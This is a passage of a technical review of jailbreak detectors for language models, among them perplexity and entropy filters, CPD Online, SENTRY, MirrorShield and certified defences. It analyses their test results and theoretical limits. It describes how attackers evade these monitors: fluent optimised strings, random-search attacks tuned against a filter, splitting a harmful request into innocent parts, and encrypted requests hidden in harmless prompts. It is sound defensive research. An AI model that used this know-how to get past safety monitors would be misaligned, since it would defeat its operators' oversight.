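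The proof also needs a starting image that the detector should accept. A jailbreak usually starts from a harmful request, which the system should refuse in any wording. A monitor that rejects the request and everything near it is correct, and there is no hidden correct label to recover. A monitor that always got this right would be a classifier of harmful and harmless prompts, so detection is no easier than classification here, even by the factor of two.

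Gluch and colleagues prove that any learnable classification task has either a defence that holds against every attacker with at most roughly the square root of the defender's computing power, or an attack that fools every defender with at most roughly the square root of the attacker's. In the proof, the defender compares two models' labels and treats disagreement as a sign of trouble. This makes sense only if there is a single right label, but two good replies to a prompt can be quite different. For tasks with many valid answers, they built a case in which neither the defence nor the attack exists when the gap in computing power is slightly smaller than in the first result. Whether a larger gap would restore the result is an open question. They also state that Tramèr's reduction doesn't apply in their setting, where attackers can submit any input.

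We can still test a claim about a text detector by asking what else would have to be true. If a perplexity filter stops every jailbreak, then no prompt below its threshold can jailbreak the model behind it. That model must therefore already refuse every harmful request written in ordinary prose. If that isn't believable for the model on its own, the claim about the filter isn't either. Alon and Kamfonas found that jailbreaks written by people score like ordinary text, which is enough to make the claim doubtful.

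For prompts the problem is best stated without any distance. Let $W$ be the set of prompts that get a particular harmful answer from the model, and let $A_\tau$ be the set of prompts whose score $s(x)$ is at most the monitor's threshold $\tau$. The monitor is safe against an attacker with a given budget if no search within that budget is likely to find a prompt in

$$W \cap A_\tau$$

This can be true because no such prompt exists, or because the ones that exist are too hard to find.

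### Counting the prompts that pass

We can roughly estimate how many strings pass a fluency filter. Suppose a language model predicts ordinary text at an average of 2 bits per token, or a perplexity of 4. (The real figure depends on the model and the text.) A typical fluent string of 60 tokens then has a probability of about $2^{-120}$. Together, these typical strings have a probability of nearly one, so there must be about $2^{120}$ of them.

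With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, the number of possible 60-token strings is

$$32{,}000^{60} \approx 2^{898}$$

A filter that accepts only fluent strings keeps one string in $2^{778}$, or about one in $10^{234}$, which still leaves $2^{120}$, or about $10^{36}$, strings. The number left would be about $10^{18}$ at 1 bit per token and about $10^{54}$ at 3 bits.

Real filters are much more permissive than this. Each 60-token string with a perplexity of at most $\tau$ has a probability of at least $\tau^{-60}$, so there are at most $\tau^{60}$ such strings. According to *Breaking the Assumptions*, Alon and Kamfonas's filter worked best with a threshold near 1,000. At a threshold of 1,000, the upper limit is $10^{180}$ strings.

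The count alone doesn't show whether any of these $10^{36}$ strings is a jailbreak. If one fluent string in $10^{40}$ worked, the set would probably contain none. If one in $10^{30}$ worked, it would contain about a million, but an attacker guessing at random would need around $10^{30}$ attempts to find one.

It also doesn't show how hard a better search would be. Suppose each of the 60 positions has four plausible tokens, which again gives $4^{60} = 2^{120}$ strings, and exactly one string works. If the attacker learns only whether the whole string worked, the search is hopeless. If the system also revealed whether each token was right, 240 attempts would be enough. Real attackers get feedback between these extremes, such as the probability that the model assigns to a compliant reply. The difficulty of the search depends far more on how much feedback they get and how well their methods use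 it than on the number of strings.

### Does text favour the attacker or the defender?

Adversarial inputs are harder to search for in text than in images. An attacker can use a gradient to predict the effect of making a pixel slightly brighter, but a token can't be changed slightly, and replacing it can change everything after it. Rando and colleagues describe optimisation over text as extremely inefficient and close to random search, and say that the best attacks often come from human experts. This should help the defender, and is probably one reason attacks on prompt monitors have matured more slowly than attacks on image detectors.

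It's less clear how long the advantage will last. Hidden gradients also made image attacks difficult until researchers learned to work around them, and *Claudini* reported that AI agents have already found better white-box search methods for language models. Boreiko and colleagues chose a simple fluency score with this problem in mind. Scoring every candidate with a large model would make attacks take much more computation, and they worried that this would be mistaken for robustness.

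Query limits help more dependably. If each attempt has an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of working and escaping the monitor, the chance of at least one success is about 1% over 100 attempts and 63% over 10,000. An operator who closes accounts after repeated alarms can therefore get real protection from an imperfect monitor. The protection is much weaker if the attacker can practise on a copy of the system, or if one successful prompt works for many requests. *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) notes that a single machine-optimised string can work for several harmful requests and several models.

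A jailbreak attacker also needs a harmful answer that is correct and useful. On CIFAR-10, the attacker needs any one of nine wrong labels and can see immediately whether the attack worked. A jailbreak may produce a reply that sounds compliant but is vague or wrong, and Rando and colleagues note that people without expertise find this hard to judge. Any change the attacker makes to lower the monitor's score must also leave the request clear enough for the model to answer.

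The defender has another advantage, which may matter more than these. An attacker who may change every pixel of an image can turn it into an ordinary photograph from another class, which any usable detector has to accept. But there is never a good reason to accept a prompt that gets a seriously harmful answer, so a perfect prompt monitor could exist even with no limit on what attackers write. Rando and colleagues discuss a version of this argument, that preventing jailbreaks may be easier because some outputs are unacceptable in any context.

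An attacker can divide a harmful request into questions that each look innocent. *LLM Censorship* (2023) raises this objection to monitoring, and also argues that deciding whether text has a forbidden meaning can be undecidable, which means that no algorithm gets every case right. Undecidability seems the weaker objection in practice, because a cautious monitor could still reject whatever it can't assess. Its usefulness would then depend on how many harmless prompts it rejected. Splitting the request is a bigger problem, because each prompt may be acceptable on its own.

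The attacker's main advantage is the freedom to choose any wording, length, language or setting. How much this helps depends on what the monitor measures. Perplexity and entropy depend heavily on form, so an attacker can often change them while still making the same request. A monitor that responded to the meaning of a request would be harder to evade, since an attacker who changes the meaning too much no longer gets the answer they want.

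### Prompts that no fast filter can recognise

Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, prove that for some language models no fast prompt filter can work. Their proof uses a time-lock puzzle, which is quick to create but slow to solve. The puzzle asks for

$$r^{(2^t)} \bmod n$$

where $n$ is the product of two secret primes. Without the primes, the only known way to get the answer is to square $r$ again and again, $t$ times, and using more computers in parallel doesn't help. Someone who knows the primes can take a shortcut. With $n = 77$, $r = 2$ and $t = 10$, the slow method takes ten squarings and gives 16. Knowing that $77 = 7 \times 11$, one can first reduce the exponent 1,024 modulo $6 \times 10 = 60$, which leaves 4, and $2^4$ is 16 straight away. In real puzzles $n$ is far too large to factor.

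The rest of the proof hides the puzzle in a prompt that looks harmless. A program that writes varied, harmless prompts makes many random choices between words. If it takes those choices from an encrypted message instead of random numbers, the prompt looks just as ordinary, because a good encrypted message looks random. The model in the proof recovers the choices, solves the puzzle to get the key, decrypts a harmful request and answers it. A filter that doesn't have time to solve the puzzle can hardly distinguish such a prompt from a harmless one by perplexity or any other score it could compute in that time.

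The theorem needs several assumptions:

- Solving the puzzle really does take many steps in sequence. This is a standard belief in cryptography, but nobody has proved it, and a quantum computer could break this kind of puzzle.
- The filter is much faster than the model. Ball and colleagues defend this on the ground that an operator with a trustworthy filter as powerful as the model could use the filter in the model's place.
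- Harmless prompts vary enough to hide the message. At 2 bits per token, a 60-token prompt has room for only about 120 bits, while a secure puzzle would need thousands.
- The model carries out the decoding procedure. Ball and colleagues construct such a model and acknowledge that its behaviour is contrived.

The last assumption limits the result most. The theorem shows that no method of building fast external filters can work for every possible model, but it leaves open whether a good filter exists for any model now in use. Ball and colleagues reply that contrived weaknesses in cryptography have often become real ones, and mention a flaw in Ethereum contracts that cost over \$60 million in 2016. Their conclusion that safety can't come from filters outside the model goes further than the theorem, though it seems fair as a warning about small filters that guard much more capable models.

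Their other results apply to filters with more time but assume more about the model, which must actively help the attacker, either by sharing a secret key with the attacker or by publishing a key the attacker can use. In both cases, no filter that runs in a practical amount of time can recognise the harmful prompts.

The theorem also does not cover many of the monitors in this field, because they read the guarded model's internal state. Such a monitor might detect the model decoding a hidden request, but Ball and colleagues do not prove either way whether entropy or feature discrepancy would reveal the decoding.

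### Certificates for prompts

Some guarantees also favour the defender. Kumar and colleagues designed a procedure called erase-and-check to defend against attacks that add a string to the end of a harmful request. It runs an ordinary safety filter, which labels text as harmful or safe, on the full prompt, then on the prompt without its last token, then without its last two, and so on up to $d$ tokens. If the filter flags any version, the procedure flags the prompt.

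Suppose the attacker adds 20 tokens to a request $P$ and $d$ is at least 20. After 20 erasures, the filter sees exactly $P$. If it recognises $P$ as harmful, the procedure catches the attack, whatever the 20 tokens were. For requests $P$ from any collection, and any added string $\alpha$ of at most $d$ tokens,

$$\mathbb{E}_P\big[\text{erase-and-check}(P + \alpha)\big] \ge \mathbb{E}_P\big[\text{filter}(P)\big]$$

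where each function is 1 for "harmful" and 0 for "safe". The TPR under attack is therefore at least the filter's TPR on plain requests, and nobody has to run an attack to measure it. With the language model Llama 2 as the filter, this was 92% on 520 harmful requests. At $d = 20$ the procedure labelled 97% of harmless prompts correctly. A small classifier trained for the task did better, with 100% on 120 harmful requests and 98% on harmless prompts.

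Those false-positive rates of 2% to 3% show one drawback of the method, since each extra check gives the filter another chance to make a mistake. If it wrongly flagged 1% of harmless texts, and its mistakes were independent, 21 checks would flag 19% of harmless prompts. The measured rates are much lower, so its mistakes evidently overlap a great deal.

Computing time is another drawback, and it rises steeply if the added tokens can go anywhere. For a 60-token prompt and $d = 20$, there are 20 endings to erase, 1,010 continuous blocks, and about $4 \times 10^{15}$ sets of exactly 20 scattered tokens. Even with the small classifier, Kumar and colleagues needed 28 seconds per prompt to check all sets of up to six scattered tokens.

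The guarantee doesn't cover rewording. It assumes that deleting a few tokens will recover a request that the filter recognises, but this doesn't work when someone has rewritten the request as a story. *Breaking the Assumptions* confirmed this with publicly available jailbreaks. Making $d$ larger wouldn't help. The underlying filter would have to recognise the request in every wording, which would make the erasures unnecessary.

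SmoothLLM, another defence with a certificate, makes $N$ copies of the prompt, changes random characters in each, and takes a majority vote on whether the model's replies show a successful jailbreak. It assumes that the attack depends on a fragile string that stops working after a certain number of character changes. If $\alpha$ now stands for the chance that the random changes break the attack in one copy, the chance that the defence succeeds is

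$$\sum_{t=\lceil N/2 \rceil}^{N} \binom{N}{t}\alpha^t(1-\alpha)^{N-t}$$

With five copies and $\alpha = 0.8$, the defence succeeds 94% of the time. A fluent request usually survives a few typos, so $\alpha$ may be much lower. At $\alpha = 0.2$ the defence succeeds only 6% of the time, which is worse than using a single altered copy, because voting helps only when $\alpha$ is above 0.5.

A more recent approach restores a measure of distance by tracking changes in a model's numerical representation of each token. *Bounded Reachability & Jailbreak Detection via Contraction-Constrained State Space Models* (Thapliyal, 2026) studies a simple linear classifier that reads tokens one at a time and updates an internal state. If each step multiplies the earlier uncertainty by at most $a$, where $a < 1$, and adds at most $b$, the total never exceeds $b/(1-a)$. With $a = 0.9$ and $b = 0.01$, the limit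 is 0.1 however long the text is. If the remaining uncertainty is too small to move the classifier's score across the threshold, no change within the limit can alter the decision.

Training the classifier to satisfy this condition raised the certified share of toxic-comment examples from 41% to 59%. The proof applies only to the simple linear classifier, and Thapliyal's results for a more complex jailbreak detector are experimental. Like a limit on edits, the distance allows a small shift in each token but not a new sentence with the same meaning.

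## Perplexity, entropy and discrepancy monitors tested on fixed sets of jailbreaks

The evidence that perplexity, entropy and discrepancy monitors catch jailbreaks comes from experiments, because no theorem guarantees that they will. Most of these experiments are static tests, in which researchers mix existing jailbreaks with harmless prompts and count the monitor's mistakes.

Many papers report the result as an F-score, which combines the TPR (also called recall, $R$) with precision $P$, the share of alarms that are real attacks:

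$$F_\beta = \frac{(1+\beta^2)\,P R}{\beta^2 P + R}$$

F1 weights precision and recall equally, and F2 gives more weight to recall. Both scores depend on the proportion of attacks in the test set. If half the prompts are attacks, a monitor that flags everything has a precision of 0.5, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.67. If one prompt in 100 is an attack, the same monitor has an F1 of 0.02.

### Perplexity filters

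The first tests used attacks from GCG (Greedy Coordinate Gradient), an algorithm that adds a string of tokens to a harmful request and keeps swapping those tokens to make the model more likely to comply. Alon and Kamfonas used it to generate 1,407 attacks from 67 requests. They added 79 human-written jailbreaks and about 175,000 harmless prompts from public datasets.

Nearly 90% of the GCG attacks had a perplexity above 1,000. All were above 200, except some that still ended in the algorithm's starting string, which Alon and Kamfonas excluded. The best single threshold was close to 1,000 and gave an F2 of 87.2%, compared with 83.3% for a threshold of 400. Some harmless prompts had perplexities ten times higher than the attacks, but many of these prompts were very short. GCG attacks are fairly long because they add a string to the end of a complete request. Alon and Kamfonas therefore trained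 a small classifier on perplexity and length, which raised F2 to 94.2%.

On the test set, this classifier caught 355 of 359 GCG attacks and none of the 23 human-written jailbreaks. The F2 scores imply about one false alarm among roughly 26,000 harmless prompts. That rate is very low, but the training and test prompts came from the same public datasets and the same attack algorithm. GCG had also produced about 20 attacks for each request, so the test set probably contained attacks that closely resembled those in the training set.

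Jain and colleagues instead set their threshold at the highest perplexity of any request in AdvBench, a collection of plainly worded harmful requests. Their filter therefore never flags those requests, and refusing them depends on the model's safety training. They tested the filter on GCG attacks that added 20 tokens and targeted five open models. At most 1% of the attacks got past the plain filter, and none got past a windowed version that scored ten tokens at a time. Without a filter, the attacks succeeded 96% of the time on the most vulnerable model and 4% on the least vulnerable.

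This way of choosing a threshold does not limit false alarms. On ordinary instructions, the false positive rate averaged 6.3% for the plain filter and 8.9% for the windowed filter, and ranged from about 2.5% to 16% depending on the model and filter. Jain and colleagues considered this too high for a filter that simply rejects prompts.

Attacks made of readable text expose a bigger weakness. *MirrorShield* (Pu, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared defences, including a perplexity filter, on three models. The filter reduced GCG's success rate from between 38% and 90% to zero, but did not change the success rates of the nine other attacks.

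*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) reports the same pattern for indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something the model retrieves, such as an email. In tests on Google's Gemini models, a perplexity threshold worked extremely well against a search algorithm that produces unreadable text and poorly against one that produces readable text. High perplexity seems to be a side effect of certain attack algorithms, and an attack can work without it.

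### CPD Online

Newer attack algorithms search for text that is both effective and fluent, which can keep the perplexity of the whole prompt within the ordinary range. CPD Online, a running-sum monitor from Alshaalan and Rodrigues, is meant to catch these attacks. It adds up $Z_t$, the number of spreads by which the entropy at each position exceeds the system prompt's median, and raises an alarm when the sum reaches a threshold $h$. The spread is 1.4826 times the median distance from the median, which matches the standard deviation for normally distributed data. The last position before the alarm where the sum was zero is the estimated start of the attack string.

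Suppose the entropies in the system prompt are 1, 2, 2, 3 and 4 bits. The median is 2, the median distance from it is 1, and the spread is about 1.48. A position in the user's message with an entropy of 3.5 bits is about one spread above the median, so it adds about 1 to the sum. A typical threshold for the language model LLaMA-2-7B was 43.9, so it would take 44 such positions in a row to trigger an alarm. A 20-token attack string would have to average 2.2 spreads above the median to trigger one. In Alshaalan and Rodrigues's plots, the sum rises abruptly during GCG attacks and more gradually during fluent ones.

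The benchmark contains 1,012 attacks from five algorithms, each a harmful request followed by an optimised string. It also contains 1,012 harmless prompts, half from a multilingual set of questions and half from a general set of instructions. On LLaMA-2-7B, CPD Online had an AUROC of 0.88, compared with 0.46 for whole-prompt perplexity.

That comparison makes the improvement look larger than it is. Alshaalan and Rodrigues chose harmless prompts with the same spread of perplexities as the fluent attacks, so the AUROC of perplexity was bound to be close to 0.5. Windowed perplexity is a better baseline because the matching did not make it uninformative, and its AUROC on the same model was 0.77. Across six models, CPD Online had an average F1 of 0.81 and windowed perplexity 0.77. On Vicuna-7B, the two tied on F1, but windowed perplexity had an AUROC of 0.85 and CPD Online 0.82.

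The threshold that maximised F1 also produced many false alarms. On LLaMA-2-7B, a fifth of the flagged prompts were harmless. Together with the F1 of 0.82, this implies a TPR of about 85% and an FPR of about 22%. In a smaller test with separately chosen prompts, the TPR was 84% and the FPR was 29%. If 4% of incoming prompts were attacks and a monitor had a TPR of 85% and an FPR of 22%, one in seven of its alarms would be for an actual attack.

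A monitor like that could still help decide when to call a slower classifier. Alshaalan and Rodrigues tried this with LLaMA Guard, a language model trained to recognise unsafe text, on 17,297 prompts, of which 4.2% were attacks. CPD Online avoided 42% of the calls to LLaMA Guard, while the share of attacks caught fell from 85% to 82%. However, they used the same prompts to pick the threshold, choosing the one that avoided the most calls without lowering the rounded F1. The threshold with the best unrounded F1 avoided only 22% of the calls.

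#### What made the difference

CPD Online's advantage does not come from its use of entropy. Alshaalan and Rodrigues also ran the monitor on log-loss, the negative log-probability that perplexity averages over tokens. They compared entropy and log-loss with and without the running sum on LLaMA-2-7B.

| How the monitor combines positions | F1 with log-loss | F1 with entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Running sum | 0.874 | 0.818 |
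| Highest single position | 0.734 | 0.699 |

The running sum added 12 to 14 points to the scores of both log-loss and entropy, and log-loss did better than entropy with or without it. Alshaalan and Rodrigues kept entropy because they could set its baseline from the system prompt.

Log-loss works so well on prompts matched for perplexity because matching equalises only the average, while a running sum also responds to where the high values fall. For example, two 60-token prompts that both average 3 bits per token have the same perplexity. Suppose the first has a log-loss of 3 bits throughout, and the second has 2 bits for the first 40 tokens and 5 bits for the last 20. With a baseline of 3, a spread of 1 and a floor of zero, the first prompt's sum stays at zero and the second's climbs to 40.

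Prompt length may also have contributed, because Alshaalan and Rodrigues matched the harmless prompts to the attacks on perplexity but not on length. In a longer prompt, the sum has more tokens over which to rise. Even if the $Z$ values are independent, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, the sum's expected peak is about 12 over 100 tokens and 39 over 1,000.

One variant in their appendix adds an extra 0.5 at every position, so the sum grows with length even when entropy stays at the baseline. This variant had a higher F1 on all six models, including an increase from 0.77 to 0.85 on Vicuna-7B. The reason may be that the attacks were longer than the harmless prompts, since each had a string added to it, or that the system prompts had unusually high entropy and the extra 0.5 corrected for that. Comparing the variant with a monitor that used only length would help to settle this,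 especially since adding length had improved Alon and Kamfonas's classifier so much.

#### Attacks left out of the calibration

In the main test, the prompts used to set the threshold included attacks from all five algorithms. A test in the appendix left out one algorithm at a time, set the threshold on the others, and measured performance on the one left out. In that test, CPD Online's average F1 was between 0.45 and 0.49, depending on how many algorithms were included.

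Much of that drop probably comes from the ratio of attacks to harmless prompts. A monitor with a TPR of 80% and an FPR of 20% has an F1 of 0.80 on 1,000 attacks and 1,000 harmless prompts, but only 0.57 on 200 attacks and the same 1,000 harmless prompts. AUROC does not depend on this ratio, and for the variant with the extra 0.5 it stayed between 0.87 and 0.90, about the same as in the main test.

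CPD Online did lose its lead over windowed perplexity, which had a slightly higher average F1 in each version of the test (0.47 to 0.51). The comparison somewhat favours windowed perplexity, because Alshaalan and Rodrigues used whichever window size worked best on each missing algorithm. Still, it gives little reason to expect CPD Online to do better on a new kind of attack.

The benchmark has no human-written jailbreaks and no attacks that reword the whole request, since CPD Online targets strings added at the end. Alshaalan and Rodrigues acknowledge that attackers may also try to keep entropy from shifting, but did not test this.

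### Entropy trends at middle layers

CPD Online uses the model's final predictions, whereas Nikolenko, Papucci and colleagues measured entropy at intermediate layers in *What Intermediate Layers Know*. They used the logit lens, which takes the internal state at a middle layer and applies the step that normally turns the last layer's state into next-token probabilities. This gives a provisional prediction at each position $t$, with entropy $H_t^{(\ell)}$ at layer $\ell$.

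The average of these entropies distinguished harmful prompts from harmless ones on some models but not others. A more successful score, which they call monotonicity, measures how consistently the entropy moves in one direction:

$$\mathrm{mono}^{(\ell)} = \frac{1}{T-2}\sum_{t=1}^{T-2} \mathbf{1}\Big[d\,\big(H_{t+1}^{(\ell)} - H_t^{(\ell)}\big) > 0\Big]$$

Here $T$ is the number of tokens, and the bracket equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 if not. The direction $d$ is −1 for Llama and Qwen, where entropy tended to fall during harmful prompts, and +1 for Gemma, where it tended to rise. If the entropies in a prompt are 5, 4, 4.5, 3 and 2, entropy falls in three of the four steps, so the score on Llama is 0.75.

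Nikolenko and colleagues paired three sets of harmful prompts with two sets of harmless ones. At a layer about two-thirds of the way through the network, monotonicity had a mean AUROC of 0.941 on Llama, 0.941 on Qwen and 0.759 on Gemma. They then replaced the harmless prompts with JailbreakBench's, which resemble harmful ones in wording and topic. One asks how to dispose of hazardous medical waste. The mean AUROC fell to 0.348 on Llama, 0.347 on Qwen and 0.436 on Gemma.

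An AUROC below 0.5 means that the monitor usually scored harmless prompts as more suspicious than harmful ones. On Llama, with one set of harmful requests, the AUROC was 0.09, so a random harmless prompt scored higher than a random harmful one 91% of the time. The ranking reversed when the harmless prompts changed, which would not happen if the signal tracked harmfulness.

It is also doubtful that the experiment involved jailbreaks. The harmful sets, AdvBench, HarmBench and StrongREJECT, consist of plain requests with no disguise or added adversarial string. Nikolenko and colleagues did not check whether the prompts got harmful answers. Their Llama and Gemma models were base versions, which had not been trained to refuse, so a jailbreak would have had little to bypass.

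The score seems to have distinguished short, direct instructions from more varied chat messages, possibly because a model's uncertainty changes fastest over the first few words, which make up more of a short prompt. Nikolenko and colleagues did not compare their score with perplexity or length, so this explanation is a guess. They also did not test whether the trend holds when someone turns a request into a long story, which is the case a jailbreak monitor has to handle.

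They conclude that the signal reflects a prompt's structure, not its harmfulness, and they call their method a diagnostic rather than a finished detector. They add that the poor result on JailbreakBench doesn't imply more false alarms in normal use, where most prompts are routine. That may be true of the overall rate, but the false alarms would fall mostly on people with legitimate questions about sensitive subjects, such as a nurse asking about medical waste.

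### SENTRY

In *Detection of Adversarial Prompts with Model Predictive Entropy*, Rubenbauer, Steindl and colleagues (2026) proposed SENTRY, a monitor that scores the start of the model's reply. They expected a safety-trained model to be confident when it answers a harmless question or refuses an openly harmful one, and less confident when a jailbreak pushes it into an answer its training discourages.

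SENTRY generates ten tokens. If they contain a typical refusal phrase, it treats the attack as unsuccessful. Otherwise it computes

$$s = \sum_{i=1}^{10} w_i\,(-\ln p_i)$$

where $p_i$ is the probability that the model gave to the $i$-th token of its reply. The weight $w_i$ reflects how much the meaning of the sentence changes without that token, and the weights add up to 1. Rubenbauer and colleagues call the score entropy, but it is really a weighted average of log-loss, because it uses only the probabilities of the tokens that the model chose.

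The monitors flag a reply if its score exceeds the third quartile for harmless prompts, so they flag the replies to a quarter of the harmless prompts used for calibration. But an operator can set this threshold without collecting any attacks.

The main test used 50 harmless prompts, 50 plain harmful requests and 50 jailbreaks. On Llama 3 8B, SENTRY caught every successful jailbreak, with a precision of 0.72 and an F1 of 0.84. Unweighted log-loss had an F1 of 0.69. On Llama 2, both methods had an F1 of 0.84. On Vicuna, SENTRY's F1 was 0.45, lower than the 0.67 for unweighted log-loss. Rubenbauer and colleagues attribute this to Vicuna's weak safety training, which is consistent with its 86% compliance rate on the plain harmful requests.

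SENTRY also beat a small version of LLaMA Guard on most models. This is weak evidence about which is better in practice, because LLaMA Guard saw only the same ten tokens, and Rubenbauer and colleagues note that it needs much more text to judge a reply.

The attacks were less varied than one would expect from their number. Rubenbauer and colleagues tried ten combinations of automatic rewriting steps on Llama 3, chose the most successful, and used it on nearly every model. On a version of Llama trained to imitate the reasoning model DeepSeek R1, the middle half of the attack scores all rounded to 0.81, which suggests that many of the replies began with the same words. SENTRY may have detected how models begin their replies to this one kind of rewriting rather than a general loss of confidence.

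A second test with 200 prompts of each type gave similar results, including an F1 of 0.81 on Llama 3 8B, but it used the same rewriting steps. Rubenbauer and colleagues list as one limitation their assumption that attackers won't optimise prompts against the monitor.

### Comparing a prompt with a harmless counterpart

Pu and colleagues' MirrorShield is closer to feature squeezing. For each prompt, it generates "mirrors", harmless sentences with similar length and grammatical structure but different content. It then compares how the model processes the prompt and the mirrors.

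The comparison uses attention entropy, which measures how widely the model spreads its attention over the tokens when it processes each one. If $H(p)$ is the attention entropy of the prompt, and $H(l_1)$ and $H(l_2)$ are those of two mirrors, the score is

$$\mathrm{RIU} = \frac{|H(l_1) - H(l_2)|}{|H(p) - H(l_1)|}$$

Pu and colleagues expect the two differences to be about equal for a harmless prompt, giving a ratio close to 1. They expect a jailbreak to differ from the first mirror much more than the mirrors differ from each other. With entropies of 3.0 for the prompt and 2.2 and 2.0 for the mirrors, the ratio is 0.2/0.8 = 0.25. MirrorShield flags prompts with a ratio below about 0.8. It then asks the model to simplify and re-examine the prompt until the ratio is high enough, instead of refusing.

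The share of attempts that got a harmful answer, averaged over ten kinds of attack, fell from 31.5% to 0.6% on Llama 2, from 73.4% to 3.6% on Vicuna and from 72.7% to 2.2% on Mistral. This measure is close to the joint evasion rate because it counts attempts that still work with the defence running. The attacks were much more varied than in the other tests and included human-readable ones that perplexity filters miss completely.

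The evidence about false alarms is weaker. On 100 harmless prompts and 100 jailbreaks, accuracy peaked at 97% at a threshold of 0.80, which Pu and colleagues chose using the same 200 prompts. Accuracy fell to 75% at a threshold of 0.90. Raising the threshold can only flag more prompts, so the additional errors must all be false alarms. At least 44 of the 100 harmless prompts therefore had ratios between 0.80 and 0.90, and a small change in the incoming prompts or in the quality of the mirrors could push many of them below the chosen threshold.

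The ratio is also likely to be noisy. If the two mirrors have almost the same entropy, the numerator is close to zero, and even a harmless prompt can look suspicious.

Pu and colleagues call MirrorShield an adaptive defence because it makes new mirrors for each prompt, but none of the ten attacks was an adaptive attack on MirrorShield. An attacker who knew about the ratio could look for prompts whose attention entropy was close to that of ordinary sentences with the same structure.

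In *Re-Triggering Safeguards within LLMs for Jailbreak Detection*, Lin, Niu and colleagues (2026) compare the model's responses to a prompt and to disturbed versions of it. They argue that successful jailbreaks are fragile because attackers usually start from a request that the model refuses and refine it until the model complies. Their monitor adds noise to the numerical representation of the prompt's last token, trying different amounts until the model refuses or the search reaches its limit. It flags the prompt if the model refuses.

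In preliminary experiments, Lin and colleagues always found an amount of noise that made the model refuse a jailbreak, while an exhaustive search found none that made it refuse a harmless prompt. The amounts that worked were scattered among others that had no effect, so a single fixed amount would miss many attacks.

The idea resembles the odds test for images, which also assumed that attacks are fragile under noise and failed once attackers imitated ordinary images. Lin and colleagues did run adaptive tests, using two existing attack methods against the model with the monitor in place.

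### What static tests can establish

A poor result in a static test is conclusive for the attacks in that test, since a well-informed attacker can still use them. A static test is therefore enough to show, without an adaptive attack, that perplexity filters miss human-written jailbreaks.

A high TPR is weaker evidence. It shows that the monitor's signal can detect attacks made by the tested methods, which is useful to an operator as long as its attackers mostly copy public methods.

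The number of attacks can make such a result look more general than it is. If a monitor catches 50 out of 50 attacks, we can be 95% confident that it catches at least 94% of attacks drawn from the same source, but this bound doesn't apply to attacks from another source. CPD Online's 1,012 attacks are closer to five observations than to a thousand for predicting performance on a new kind of attack, and SENTRY's 50 are closer to one.

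False-positive rates carry over better because they depend on the harmless prompts and the threshold, neither of which an attacker can change by rewriting a jailbreak. A static test is therefore the right way to measure them, provided its harmless prompts resemble the traffic the monitor will see. These rates are already discouraging for several monitors. CPD Online and SENTRY had false-positive rates of roughly 20% or more at the thresholds their designers chose.

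Static tests also help identify which part of a monitor makes it effective, as the comparison of log-loss and entropy did for CPD Online.

The table lists the monitors with the access each one needs and whether its designers tested it against attacks aimed at it.

| Monitor and signal | Access needed | Attacks in the static test | Headline result | Adaptive test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity and length (Alon and Kamfonas) | Text of the prompt, scored by GPT-2 | GCG and human-written jailbreaks | Caught 355 of 359 GCG attacks and 0 of 23 human-written ones | None |
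| Plain and windowed perplexity (Jain and colleagues) | Token probabilities | GCG | Missed at most 1%; average FPR of 6.3% (plain) and 8.9% (windowed) | Yes |
| CPD Online, running sum of entropy (Alshaalan and Rodrigues) | Next-token probabilities | Five algorithms that add a string | AUROC 0.88 on LLaMA-2-7B | None |
| Entropy trend at a middle layer (*What Intermediate Layers Know*) | Internal states | Plain harmful requests | AUROC 0.941 on Llama; 0.348 with similar harmless prompts | None |
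| SENTRY, weighted log-loss of the reply (Rubenbauer and colleagues) | Probabilities of ten output tokens | Mostly one combination of rewriting steps | F1 0.84 on Llama 3 8B; 0.45 on Vicuna | None |
| MirrorShield, attention entropy compared with mirrors (Pu and colleagues) | Attention weights and a separate model to write mirrors | Ten varied methods | Attack success on Llama 2 fell from 31.5% to 0.6% | None |
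| Refusal after added noise (Lin and colleagues) | Token representations; a version for closed models uses a substitute model | Five varied methods | Noise triggered refusals for all jailbreaks and no harmless prompts in preliminary experiments | Yes, with two attack methods |

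## Prompt monitors tested against attackers who know them

One of the earliest adaptive tests of a prompt monitor went much better for the defender than the record of image detectors would lead one to expect. Jain and colleagues gave the attacker full knowledge of their perplexity filters and used GCG to optimize prompts for both low perplexity and a harmful answer. On 100 harmful requests, the two goals conflicted. An attack that passed the plain filter almost every time passed the windowed filter only 20% of the time. With more weight on low perplexity, the attack worked less often than sending the harmful request alone. Their best variant got the harmful answer 52% of the time and passed the windowed filter 32% of the time, so at most 32% of its attempts did both.

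An attack on images would probably have met both goals easily in the same position. Jain and colleagues attributed the difference to weak search algorithms for text. One gradient calculation can be enough to attack an image classifier, whereas GCG needs thousands of model evaluations and 100,000 to a million times as much computation. They were therefore cautiously hopeful that simple filters would be more useful for text than they had been for images, but warned that text search might or might not improve rapidly.

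### Stronger attacks on perplexity filters

Within about a year, Boreiko and colleagues got past the same kind of windowed filter with a different algorithm, which improves a prompt by random search. On Llama 2, the attack succeeded on 90% of 50 harmful requests without a filter and on 62% with the windowed filter. The same prompts all passed a plain filter too. Evading the windowed filter took about seven times as much computation, but a rough calculation still puts that at less than an hour on one data-centre GPU.

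They also tested their own filter, the simple word-statistics model described earlier, on ten language models. It stopped nearly all of the random-search attacks that ignored it, so a static test with this algorithm would have made it look almost perfect. Attacks that took the filter into account got the harmful answer and passed the filter 82% of the time on average, compared with an 89% success rate without the filter.

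Three algorithms designed to write readable prompts lost little or nothing to the filter, but their average success rates against it were only 10% to 19%. The random search did much better because it was a stronger attack to begin with and kept most of its strength under the constraint.

The two teams also used different thresholds. Jain and colleagues' windowed filter flagged about 9% of harmless instructions, while Boreiko and colleagues set theirs to flag 0.1%. This difference must explain some of the filter's apparent decline. When Boreiko and colleagues tightened their word-statistics filter to reject 5% of ordinary text, it was hard to get the attack to succeed more than 25% of the time on Llama 2.

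A strict perplexity filter gives some protection against an informed attacker, but it also blocks harmless users. Even at the lenient setting, the word-statistics filter rejected 29% of requests translated into German and 69% of those in Finnish, compared with 0.3% in English and none in Chinese or Korean. These requests were harmful, but the filter doesn't measure harm, so it would probably reject many ordinary German and Finnish prompts too.

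### Twelve defences in one study

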